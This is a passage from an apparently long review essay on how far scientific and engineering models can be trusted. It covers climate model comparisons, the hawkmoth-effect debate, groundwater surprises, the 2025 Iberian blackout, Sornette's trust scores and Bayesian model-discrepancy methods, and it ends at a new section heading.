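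Weapons and engineering modellers take a harsher view of agreement between models. Timothy Trucano and co-authors at Sandia wrote that using code comparisons for validation is "improper and dangerous". They were criticising the common habit of comparing codes with each other instead of with anything independent. Sornette and colleagues accept the warning and extend it to climate models, but they still see a limited use for comparisons. They liken a comparison to a statistical test that can favour code 1 over code 2 but cannot show that either is valid.

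Despite this criticism, comparing models has two uses. A modeller can check a simple, approximate code against a more detailed one, provided that someone has tested the detailed one against the real world. Comparisons also help to find mistakes. Sornette and colleagues report that the participating models improved on average in two international projects on how light travels through clouds and through plant canopies. They add that agreement between several complex models naturally builds confidence in modelling as a whole, though it does not validate any individual model. Even this confidence depends on the models being independent, since two copies of one model will always agree.

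Observed trends now provide a much stronger test of climate models than they did a generation ago. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) review the results in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. Models have correctly represented the warming of the Earth's surface, the faster warming of the Arctic and the cooling of the stratosphere. Their record is worse for some regional patterns. Most models show the eastern tropical Pacific warming since about 1980, while the real ocean there has warmed little or even cooled. Models also show the air over dry regions becoming moister as it warms, but measurements show little or no increase in moisture.

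A mismatch between a model and observations may have causes other than a wrong response to greenhouse gases. The Earth has followed only one of the many courses that natural variability would have allowed, so modellers run the same model many times from slightly different starting states. Suppose that the runs warm a region by 0.20°C per decade on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08°C, and that the region has really cooled by 0.05°C per decade. The observed trend is then about three standard deviations from the average, too far to dismiss easily as chance. But the model may have too little natural variability, the modellers may have supplied the wrong history of air pollution, or the measurements may be wrong.

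The Pacific shows how agreement among models can mislead. Nearly all the models simulated warming in the eastern Pacific, so comparing them with one another would have made the result look reliable. The mismatch with observations matters beyond the region because the pattern of Pacific warming affects clouds and therefore how fast the whole planet warms.

### A slightly wrong model of a fish pond

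Known errors such as these are large enough to measure. A group that included the philosopher Roman Frigg and the statistician Leonard Smith made the more radical claim that even an error too small to notice can ruin a forecast. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith write that a modeller can be as close as one likes to the correct equations and still be far from the correct solutions.

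The name is a play on the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow until detailed prediction becomes impossible. Forecasters deal with this by running a model from many slightly different starting states and turning the spread of results into probabilities. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that this method fails when the model itself is slightly wrong.

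Their example is a pond whose fish population is a fraction x of the most it could hold. The modeller believes that next week's population will be

u = 4x(1 − x)

In fact, after simplifying the equation that Frigg and colleagues use, it will be

0.98u + 0.02u²

For any given x, the two results differ by at most 0.005. Suppose the modeller knows the population is between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Four weeks later, the model gives about 0.022 and the true figure is about 0.025. After eight weeks, the model puts the population between 0.42 and 0.48, but the true range is 0.32 to 0.37, so the forecast assigns zero probability to the true value.

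Differences in this system double every week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to 0.64 in seven weeks. The spread of the forecast grows at the same rate but starts out smaller than the error in the model, so for several weeks it is too narrow to include the truth.

Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting points through both equations. The two sets of results overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,048 different sets of starting points. At eight weeks, the model's probabilities were about right in a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as misleading as in the first experiment.

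Even the four-week forecasts, which looked accurate, were poor enough to lose money. Frigg and colleagues imagine a casino that divides the possible populations into 32 slots, as on a roulette wheel, and sets its odds from the model. If the model gives a slot a probability of 1 in 100, a winning bet of £1 returns £100. If the real probability is 1 in 20, the same £1 bet returns £5 on average. Nine gamblers who knew no more than the casino each bet a tenth of their money on slots within a certain range of odds. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times as much money as they started with. In repeated trials, most casinos that started with £1 million went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than about 40.

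No gambler made money when the casino capped its payouts by treating every event as at least 20 per cent likely. But such odds are no longer probabilities, because the figures for an event and its opposite can add up to more than 100 per cent. Frigg and colleagues concluded that modellers should not treat a model's output as probabilities for decisions without special justification, though an imperfect model can still help people understand a system. They particularly criticised UKCP09, a set of British climate projections detailed enough to forecast the hottest day in central London in 2080.

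### Whether the pond resembles the climate

One objection is that the pond resembles a weather forecast more than a climate projection. According to a summary by their later collaborators, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) point out in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that climate projections, which estimate how long-run averages change when, for example, greenhouse gases increase, do not depend on knowing today's exact state. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg treat the pond as an argument by analogy and look for where the analogy fails. The pond results partly support them, since the two sets look alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, when both have spread out into nearly the same long-run pattern.

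Frigg and colleagues reply that this need not happen in other systems, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern while greenhouse gases are changing it. They are right that it isn't guaranteed. If the true rule for the pond were 3.990267x(1 − x), the model would be wrong by at most 0.0024 in any week, less than half the error in their example. Yet the real population would eventually settle into a repeating cycle of five values, while the model's would keep fluctuating irregularly. Such exceptions are rare, however. The mathematician Michael Jakobson proved in 1981 that their share of the possible multipliers shrinks towards zero as the multipliers approach 4.

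*An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) is also mainly about how common the exceptions are. To argue that the pond was typical, Frigg and colleagues had relied on theorems about structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property. But Nabergall and colleagues explain that a system lacks it if even one nearby equation produces a different pattern, and that this equation need not produce a large error. They note that the solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict it very well.

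They add that the theorems do not apply to the pond. The standard definition of structural stability covers only rules that can be run backwards, and the pond's rule cannot be, because populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. This undermines the general argument from structural stability but does not affect the experiment. Frigg and colleagues had already called their general claims plausible, not proved.

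Nabergall and colleagues also object to calling two models "close" if they nearly agree after one step. By that standard, adding a tiny amount of any other rule to a model still gives a close model, so it is unsurprising that some close models go badly wrong. They want evidence that errors in real weather and climate models resemble the error in the pond example. That demand is reasonable for long-run averages but less convincing for a detailed short-term forecast. A chaotic system amplifies small differences whatever their source, and the error in the pond example did not need a special form to grow.

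Frigg and colleagues wrote that their argument cast no doubt on human-caused climate change, since basic physics and observations also provide evidence for it. Nabergall and colleagues replied that scientists need models to estimate how the climate would have developed without human influence. An argument that discredited nearly all nonlinear models would therefore weaken the case for human causes, even if its proponents said otherwise.

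Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, an error in its structure limits its ability to give probabilities that people can use for decisions. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the 2014 claim that the slightest such error compromises any nonlinear model, but it does not establish how large the limit is for a particular climate model.

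The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because Nabergall and colleagues also consider detailed regional projections especially difficult. They blame known shortcomings, such as coarse grids and poorly understood processes, which modellers can work to reduce. If Frigg and colleagues are right, some of the difficulty would remain however good the models became. Weather forecasters can find out how much this matters by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened, and can widen their stated uncertainty if necessary, but climate modellers can't do this for a projection of the hottest day in London in 2080.

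## How often models in use meet surprises

Outside weather forecasting, evidence on how often unknown unknowns turn up comes mostly from small collections of cases and investigations of single failures. Very little of it separates surprises that involved emergence from those that did not.

### Groundwater models that new data overturned

Before setting up equations or calibrating them, a groundwater modeller builds a conceptual model of the rock layers, the system's edges and the ways water gets in and out. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defined a surprise as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and estimated that surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses.

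This definition excludes ordinary errors in parameters. Suppose a modeller assumes that a layer of clay protects a town's wells from polluted water above it. If new measurements show that the clay is 8 metres thick instead of 10, the modeller just changes a number, but a gap found by drilling a new borehole would require a different account of where the wells get their water.

Bredehoeft cites several post-audits, in which hydrologists compare an old model's predictions with later measurements. They include studies of the Blue River basin in Nebraska, the artificial refilling of an aquifer in California's Coachella Valley, and the spread of radioactive and chemical waste through an aquifer in Idaho.

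Bredehoeft calls the data behind the estimate limited. If 10 models in a random sample of 40 met a surprise, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between 14 and 40 per cent. Post-audits are also not a random sample. Hydrologists may be more likely to revisit a model that seems to have gone wrong, which would make the rate too high. But a model can meet a surprise only if somebody collects new data, so a model that nobody checks will look sound, which would make the rate too low. The rate is also per analysis rather than per year, although a model followed for 20 years has more chances to fail than one followed for five.

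A modeller may have considered the correct conceptual model and rejected it, so some of these surprises were probably not unknown unknowns. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, reserve that term for conceptual models that the existing data have not yet revealed. They reviewed 59 studies that had tried to reduce the risk of surprises by developing several conceptual models side by side. Ideally these models would cover every plausible possibility, but they report that several researchers consider this impossible in practice. Only 33 of the studies stated the model's purpose at the outset, and without a stated purpose nobody can tell whether a surprise affects the quantity of interest.

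### Why two hydrologists gave up the word "validation"

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had earlier argued that validation is a futile objective, using case histories from the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico, and the Coachella Valley. They traced errors in groundwater models to faulty concepts, numerical mistakes and poor parameter estimates, and concluded that calibration does not produce a unique solution.

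A simplified aquifer shows why. Rain soaks evenly into a strip of land between a river and a ridge, and the water flows underground to the river. The water table under the ridge then stands above the river by

h = wL² / (2T)

where w is the rate at which rain soaks in, L is the distance from the ridge to the river, and T measures how easily the rock lets water through. If w is 0.0005 metres a day, L is 2,000 metres and T is 100 square metres a day, h is 10 metres. Doubling both w and T also gives 10 metres, so measurements of the water table cannot distinguish the two models. But the rain supplies 1 cubic metre of water a day for each metre of riverbank in the first model and 2 in the second. If wells pump out 1.5, they take more than the rain supplies according to the first model and less according to the second.

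The two hydrologists stopped using the word for the same reasons that Oreskes and colleagues later did. Nobody can prove a model true, and the public takes "validated" to mean "correct", as Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) wrote in *Ground-water models*. Neither reason has much to do with emergence. The two aquifer models above differ only in the values of two parameters, and a modeller could tell them apart by measuring the flow into the river.

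### Error bars that were too short

Physics measurements provide a larger record of overlooked errors, in systems much simpler than an aquifer. Physicists publish a value with an estimate of how far off it might be, and a more precise measurement years later shows whether that estimate was large enough.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this comparison in 1986 for physical constants such as the speed of light. If scientists judged their errors correctly, only 2 per cent of true values would fall outside limits meant to contain 98 per cent of them. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7 per cent fell outside in a set of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent.

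Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with recent ones that were at least four times as precise. The electron mass recommended in 1961, for instance, was 3.3 of its own standard errors away from the 1990 value. Depending on the field, between 15 and 30 per cent of the old values were more than two standard errors from the newer ones, compared with the 5 per cent or so that the usual bell curve predicts. About 5 per cent were more than four standard errors away, some 700 times as many as the bell curve predicts. Shlyakhter excluded values ten or more standard errors away to leave out major blunders, so the full record is worse.

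Such results can arise even if most scientists are only moderately overconfident. Suppose half of all laboratories state their standard error correctly and the other half state a third of the true figure. About 28 per cent of all the laboratories' results will then differ from the true value by more than two stated standard errors.

Shlyakhter found a similar pattern outside physics, when laboratories remeasured uranium in about 200 soil samples from around a former weapons plant in Ohio. Shlyakhter also examined forecasts, using the United Nations' 1973 projections of national populations in 1985 and several American projections of energy use in 1990. On the curves that fit the data best, about a tenth of physical measurements and a third of forecasts are off by more than three standard errors, compared with one in 370 on the bell curve.

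Populations and energy markets are complex systems, so emergence could explain this difference by adding to the unknown unknowns. But there are other possible explanations. Predicting the future is harder than measuring something that stays the same. The forecasters also gave only high and low estimates, and Shlyakhter had to assume that they meant these ranges to contain the truth 68 per cent of the time. The measurements are more informative, because they show that people often overlook important errors even where no collective behaviour is involved. An unsuspected fault in an instrument is an error of this kind, like the stopwatch that runs fast.

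### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the failure to many interacting factors and calls it the first of its kind because rising voltage drove the collapse.

Understanding the blackout requires some knowledge of reactive power, which Bialek (2026) explains for non-specialists in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs this reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one may produce it. Because reactive power is hard to send over long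 distances, operators have to control voltage locally.

The following sequence comes from the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from a detailed account of its 472-page report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage oscillated in two episodes of a few minutes each. Operators reduced exports and reconnected transmission lines. This damped the oscillations, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage.
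2. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules made them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less, even though the voltage was rising.
3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected itself because of high voltage. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and all the reactive power that those plants had been absorbing.
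4. About 20 seconds later, plants producing 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by another 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained.
5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Five seconds later the last link to France was gone and the system had collapsed.

The cascade works like the bankruptcies in Mark-0, where each firm that failed pushed the others closer to their own limit. A plant protects its equipment by disconnecting at high voltage, but many plants disconnecting in quick succession bring down the grid.

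The panel found several weaknesses that allowed the cascade. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on the large coils that absorb it, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of that capacity was connected. Many plants had protection settings that departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435.

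### What people had and had not foreseen

Bialek describes the direct cause as an "unexpected interaction" between the oscillations and voltage stability, and notes that researchers had paid much less attention to high voltage than to low. The designers of the automatic defence plans had likewise prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, in which cutting off customers restores the balance. The plans worked as designed, but Bialek explains that cutting off customers in this case tended to raise the voltage further. The panel also found that rooftop solar installations, which grid operators could hardly monitor, had disconnected in large numbers.

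Others think the danger was visible. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits before, often causing plants to disconnect. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants, paid for this review, so they had an interest in who was blamed. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed certain generators for not controlling voltage as the regulations required. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, considers the root cause institutional, because regulations had kept renewable plants from using equipment certified to control voltage.

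Albustami and Taha (2025) argue in *The Iberian Blackout* that the minute-by-minute course of the blackout was hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind the cascade were observable beforehand. They simulated a 2,000-node grid with the same weaknesses, including plants modelled on those at Granada and Badajoz. A drop in renewable output caused a collapse with the same sequence of events as the real blackout. When they let the plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, none disconnected.

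Albustami and Taha also tested smaller grids with and without the relays that disconnect plants at high voltage. In the worst case for each of three grids, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected. Without the relays, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage that would have disconnected them. Most of the plants therefore disconnected because others had, which is good evidence that the cascade was collective behaviour. However, Albustami and Taha knew from the investigation what to include in their model, and they have not yet compared their method with measurements from a real grid.

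### What the investigators say about models

The panel's simplified diagram of causes does not include a faulty simulation. The panel used simulations after the event and found that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It also found that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

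Before the blackout, operational planning found no violations and the regional coordination centres declared the system secure, according to a commentary from Alba, a Greek business school. Albustami and Taha note that standard security software tests whether the main network would stay within its limits if one element failed, but does not account for the voltages at which relays inside individual plants will act. This could explain why the checks missed the danger, although EPRI notes that the published reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

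Better software would not have been enough without better data. When Albustami and Taha gave their method only measurements from the main network, it could not reach a conclusion about 98 per cent of the plants. The panel later had a similar problem. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that the owners of some plants had no recordings showing why the plants disconnected, and that many events were too close together to put in a definite order.

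The panel recommends that grid operators share models of how the grid responds to disturbances, and that they save a common snapshot of the grid immediately after any major event so that investigators can simulate the event accurately.

### Sorting the surprises

A surprise can come from a part missing from the model, a missing interaction, or a consequence of known rules that nobody had explored. The table applies these categories to the cases above and two from earlier sections.

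| Case | Source of the surprise | Was the surprise collective behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater surprises | Probably a missing part in most cases | Not as far as anyone has shown |
| Errors in physical measurements | Missing part | No |
| Population and energy forecasts | Not sorted by cause | Unknown |
| Rooftop panels and relay settings in Spain | Missing part | No |
| First oscillation before the blackout | Missing interaction | Possibly |
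| Voltage cascade | Unexplored consequence of known rules | Yes |
| Millennium Bridge | Missing interaction | Yes |
| Wind disruption of 2016 | Missing interaction in the standard explanation, unexplored consequence in some climate models | Yes |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The groundwater entry is based on the contents of a conceptual model, which are largely layers, faults, boundaries and sources of water. A surprise about any of these most likely means that the model was missing a part, but the rate of 20 to 30 per cent covers surprises from all causes. The three case histories of 1992 do not fit the table well, because they mainly illustrate the known problem that different models can fit the same data.

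The voltage cascade counts as an unexplored consequence because engineers understood every step in it, and a simulation built from standard components reproduced it. For an operator whose software left out the relays, though, it was a missing interaction. The first oscillation is harder to classify. Bialek cites it as an example of how thousands of inverters, the devices that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, can together behave in ways that engineers do not yet fully understand. But investigators traced it to the controls of one plant, so it may have required far fewer inverters.

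This list can't give a reliable percentage. Its three clear cases of emergence are included only because they were surprising enough for people to investigate. Surprises affected 20 to 30 per cent of the groundwater analyses, so the share affected by emergence could be anywhere from zero to that rate. The low end seems more likely, given what groundwater models usually leave out. The evidence still supports the weaker conclusion that unknown unknowns are common even without emergence, and that emergence caused some of the most disruptive ones.

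### What a better record would need

A better record would follow a random sample of models, chosen when people first use them for a decision, for a fixed period whether or not anything goes wrong. The modellers would write down the alternatives they had considered, so that others could later tell an unknown unknown from a possibility the modellers had rejected. Researchers would need about 200 models of each kind to detect reliably that surprises affect 20 per cent of models of complex systems but only 10 per cent of models of simple ones.

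They would also need a consistent way to classify causes. They could keep the original model in working order and rerun it after a surprise. If the model reproduces the event once somebody enters the right conditions, the event was an unexplored consequence of the model. If it does so only after somebody adds a part or an interaction, that addition is what was missing. The researchers could then simulate each part separately, as Albustami and Taha effectively did when they removed the relays. If the effect disappears, the surprise was collective.

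Near misses would provide many more cases than disasters. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation. The aim is to find faulty settings before they contribute to another blackout, but the investigations would also show how often one disconnection leads to others.

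## Methods for scoring trust and estimating unknown error

Surprises are fairly common, so modellers would like to allow for them before they happen. Sornette and colleagues propose scoring a model's record of tests. Statisticians instead add a term for the model's unknown error, and a group of engineers has adapted this idea to quantities that nobody can measure in advance. The question for emergence is whether any of these methods gives a different answer when the model lacks something important that nobody has thought of.

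### A score that changes with every test

Sornette and colleagues start a new model with a trust value of 1 and update it in a loop:

1. Someone carries out an experiment, and the model calculates what the outcome should be.
2. The testers grade how well the two agree.
3. They judge how novel the test is, given the tests that came before it.
4. They multiply the trust value by a number F, which depends on the grade and the novelty. The result is the starting value for the next test.

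Several formulas for F would serve their purpose. The one they use in their examples is

F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Its value is about 0.1 at 0.1, 0.76 at 1 and almost exactly 1 at 10. The ratio p/q measures fit by comparing the probability of the model, given the data, with the probability that some other conceivable model is compatible with the same data. If p/q is above 1, the model passes and trust rises. The number c measures novelty, or how well the test explores aspects of the model and the real system that could reveal new flaws.

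Where no formal statistics are available, they use three marks for each quantity, which give these values of F:

| Fit | Marginally useful test (c = 1) | Substantially new test (c = 10) | Important new test (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (p/q = 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
| Marginal (p/q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good (p/q = 10) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

One test can roughly triple the trust value at most, but it can remove nearly all of it. Sornette and colleagues intended this asymmetry because a reputation takes a long time to build and a single failure can destroy it.

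q is hard to determine because "other conceivable models" includes models that nobody has yet conceived, and nobody can calculate how well those would fit. In practice, the testers have to choose a reference level or assign p/q directly, as Sornette and colleagues do in most of their examples.

### The earthquake model and its sixth test

The main example is the Olami–Feder–Christensen model of earthquakes, which represents a region of the Earth's crust as a grid of blocks under slowly rising stress. When the stress on a block reaches a limit, the block slips and passes a fixed share of its stress to each of its four neighbours. If the limit is 1 and the share is 0.2, a neighbour with a stress of 0.85 goes over the limit and slips too. The slipping may stop there or spread across much of the grid, and each avalanche of slips represents an earthquake. The rules do not specify aftershocks or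 how common large earthquakes should be, so these features of the model are emergent.

Sornette and colleagues grade the model as follows:

| Test | c | p/q | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proportion of small and large earthquakes | 10 | Perfect fit | 2.4 |
| 2a. Foreshocks and aftershocks occur and cluster realistically | 100 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 2b. How quickly their rates rise and fall | 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
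| 3. Larger earthquakes have more aftershocks | 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 4. Larger earthquakes have more foreshocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Where aftershocks start | 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 6. Earthquakes cluster on faults | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

After five tests, the trust value is 2.4 × 2.9 × 0.47 × 2.4 × 1 × 2.4, or about 18.8. Sornette and colleagues take this to suggest that the model is validated as useful for earthquake statistics, at least for the properties tested. But real earthquakes occur mostly along faults, and the model does not reproduce this at all. The sixth test reduces the trust value to 0.0075, and they conclude that the model cannot serve as a realistic predictor of earthquakes.

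The model lacked faults from the start, but the score of 18.8 did not reflect this. The failure appeared only when somebody added faults to the list of tests, which was easy because every seismologist knows about them. If nobody had known about faults, the score would have stayed at 18.8, because it can account for a surprise only after somebody has found it.

Scores also fell with further testing in two of their other examples. A model of financial returns scored 7 after two tests and 0.012 after four. A model of how sunlight passes through clouds scored 7 after four tests and 0.003 after a fifth. The fifth test also showed that the earlier good fits were misleading, because the simple formula behind them does not hold for typical clouds.

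### How much the score depends on judgement

The testers have to choose c, and Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that they must rely mainly on the judgement of experts, who will often disagree. If the experts had given the fault test a c of 10 instead of 100, the final score would have been 0.07, and the model would still have failed. With a c of 1, the score would have been about 9, and the model would have passed. Sornette and colleagues reject a c of 1 as unrealistic because faults are so important in seismology. That is fair, but it depends on already knowing that faults are important. With a newly discovered effect, experts might not know whether c should be 1 or 100.

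The fourth test is more debatable. The model predicts that larger earthquakes have more foreshocks, which nobody has observed in real earthquakes. Sornette and colleagues treat the result as neutral because the effect may be absent or the data may be too poor to show it. Experts who thought the data were good enough might have chosen a c of 10 and a poor fit. The score after five tests would then have been about 0.07 instead of 18.8.

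Sornette and colleagues accept that the score needed to validate a model is also subjective and may depend on the model's use. They call the financial model's 7 "a clear validation signal", but consider 6.5 too low for a compelling validation of Cuervo, the fluid code from Los Alamos.

They also claim that success in all the other tests combined cannot make up for one failure in a novel and important test. This is true of the tests they list, but not of their formula in general. Each success in an important new test multiplies trust by 2.9, so eight successes multiply it by about 5,000, which more than cancels the factor of 0.0004 from the fault test. The seven successes they list for quantum mechanics, which give a score of about 1,400, would almost cancel it. Seventeen successes would offset even a fit of exactly zero with c at 100. Only a complete failure in an infinitely novel test reduces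 the score to zero permanently.

A modeller who wants one decisive failure to rule out a model therefore has to add a separate rule for it. That rule would have to specify which use of the model is ruled out, since Sornette and colleagues still consider the earthquake model helpful for illustrating some statistical properties. Vugrin and colleagues mention this kind of trust building among approaches with unresolved issues, partly because researchers studying complex systems can rarely control every condition well enough to repeat an experiment.

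### A term for the model's own error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, dealt with unknown error by writing it into the equation that connects a model to its data:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement made under conditions x, η is the model's output with parameters θ, and ε is random measurement error. The new term, δ, is the model-form error, which statisticians call model discrepancy. The National Research Council specifies that this is the error that remains even at the best parameter values. The modeller estimates the unknown δ together with θ.

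Since δ could be any curve, the modeller has to say which curves are plausible. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. The modeller specifies how far the curve is likely to stray from zero and how quickly it can change, and the data then narrow down the possibilities. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) uses the same equation and relies on these settings to express what physicists know about a theory's weaknesses.

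In 2014 Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan published a study of a very simple case, a machine that turns effort into work. The modeller believes that work equals βx, where x is the effort and β the machine's efficiency. In fact friction causes losses, and the work is

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The true efficiency, which the machine reaches only at very low effort, is 0.65. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β that a modeller gets by ignoring the discrepancy and fitting a straight line. The standard errors are in brackets:

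| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate is about three standard errors from the truth with 11 measurements and almost seven with 91. The estimate hardly changes, but the modeller becomes more confident in it. The entry 0.656 is close to the truth by luck, and the estimate from the larger sample in the same column is further away.

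In a second example, the same mistake leads to a wrong prediction. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. With 91 measurements from the first unit of time, O'Hagan's model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. The stated standard error of the peak temperature is about 1.6, so the prediction is off by more than four standard errors.

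### Why the correction needs prior knowledge

Including δ makes the uncertainty in the estimate of β more realistic. The range of plausible values becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate. In O'Hagan's results, however, the range still does not include the true value, 0.65.

The data determine only the sum of βx and δ(x). At an effort of 4, the real machine does 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives this result, and so does 0.55 with −0.03 or 0.5 with +0.17. Many such pairs fit at every level of effort, so even unlimited data could not determine β. The estimate of β therefore depends on the settings of the Gaussian process. Under these settings a discrepancy near zero is the most likely, so the estimate tends to be close to the slope of the best straight line.

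Predictions within the range of the data avoid this problem because they need only the sum. O'Hagan finds that they are good and improve with more data. Far outside the range, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero, so the prediction is just the calibrated model's. If β came out at 0.57, for instance, the model would predict 11.4 units of work at an effort of 20, where the real machine does only 6.5. The prediction would have a wide margin of error, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too narrow. An effect too small to notice in the tested range can grow without limit beyond it, so no automatic setting could guarantee a wide enough margin.

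O'Hagan's remedy is to build more knowledge about the discrepancy into the method. Someone who suspects friction knows that the loss is zero at zero effort and then grows, so O'Hagan restricts δ to curves that start flat at zero and are falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. This kind of knowledge improves the chance of finding the true β. Extrapolation needs even more of it, because the modeller must also know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no data.

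This limits what the method can do about unknown unknowns. Within the range of the data, δ can pick up the effect of friction even if nobody has thought of friction, whereas the trust score can do so only if a test fails. But the modeller can't learn the true efficiency or predict the work at high effort without already knowing roughly what is missing.

### Recent work on model-form error

More recent work has refined this method, but the method still requires prior knowledge. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) includes an example in which a simple model does not fit the experiments used to estimate gravity. Adding a discrepancy term widens the range of the estimate, and the wider range contains the real value. *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (2026) uses a few runs of a more accurate model to correct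 one that takes less compute. It describes the prior assumptions as crucial when data are scarce, because they guide the correction where the data provide little information.

*Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) addresses the confusion between parameters and discrepancy. The orthogonal approach restricts the correction to forms that a change in the parameters could not produce. For the simple machine, this would make β the slope of the best-fitting line, so the data could determine it. But that slope is 0.565 for efforts from 0.1 to 4 and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. β would be clearly defined, but it would describe the fit over a particular range and not the machine's true efficiency.

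*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including a discrepancy if the errors that remain after calibration form a smooth or correlated pattern, or if the model neglects an important physical effect. Modellers can apply the latter condition only to effects they know they have left out. A pattern in the errors could reveal an unknown omission, but only if the pattern is visible. A modeller with 11 measurements of the simple machine would see no pattern, because over efforts from 0.1 to 4 the machine departs from the best straight line by less than 0.1, while the standard errors in O'Hagan's table imply measurement noise of about 0.25.

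*Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) tests another method on the simple machine, treating the straight line as a simplified version of an exact model. The paper's iterative algorithm did not capture the variance well. Such a comparison can measure the error from simplifying a model, but it cannot detect anything missing from both models.

Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, make this distinction explicit by calling a discrepancy "internal" if modellers can assess it by experimenting on the simulator itself. Suppose an epidemic model with a constant infection rate predicts 1,000 cases. The modellers run it 200 more times, letting the rate drift slightly over time, and get an average of 1,100 cases with a standard deviation of 150. They can keep using the simple version, but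 add 100 to its prediction and treat the result as uncertain by 150. They can assess other simplifications the same way, for example by adding random noise at each step, solving the equations on a finer grid or varying conditions that the program normally holds fixed.

"External" discrepancy is everything that such experiments cannot reach, including undiscovered science. To estimate it, Goldstein and colleagues imagine a better model that nobody can run and state how its results might differ from those of the existing one. In earlier work on a possible shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, for example, researchers added a hypothetical extra compartment to a simple model to represent flows that it left out. The resulting estimate is more cautious than assuming zero discrepancy, but it depends on the modellers' opinion of how incomplete their model is, and people who overlook an effect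 may also underestimate how much they have overlooked.

### Predicting a quantity that nobody has measured

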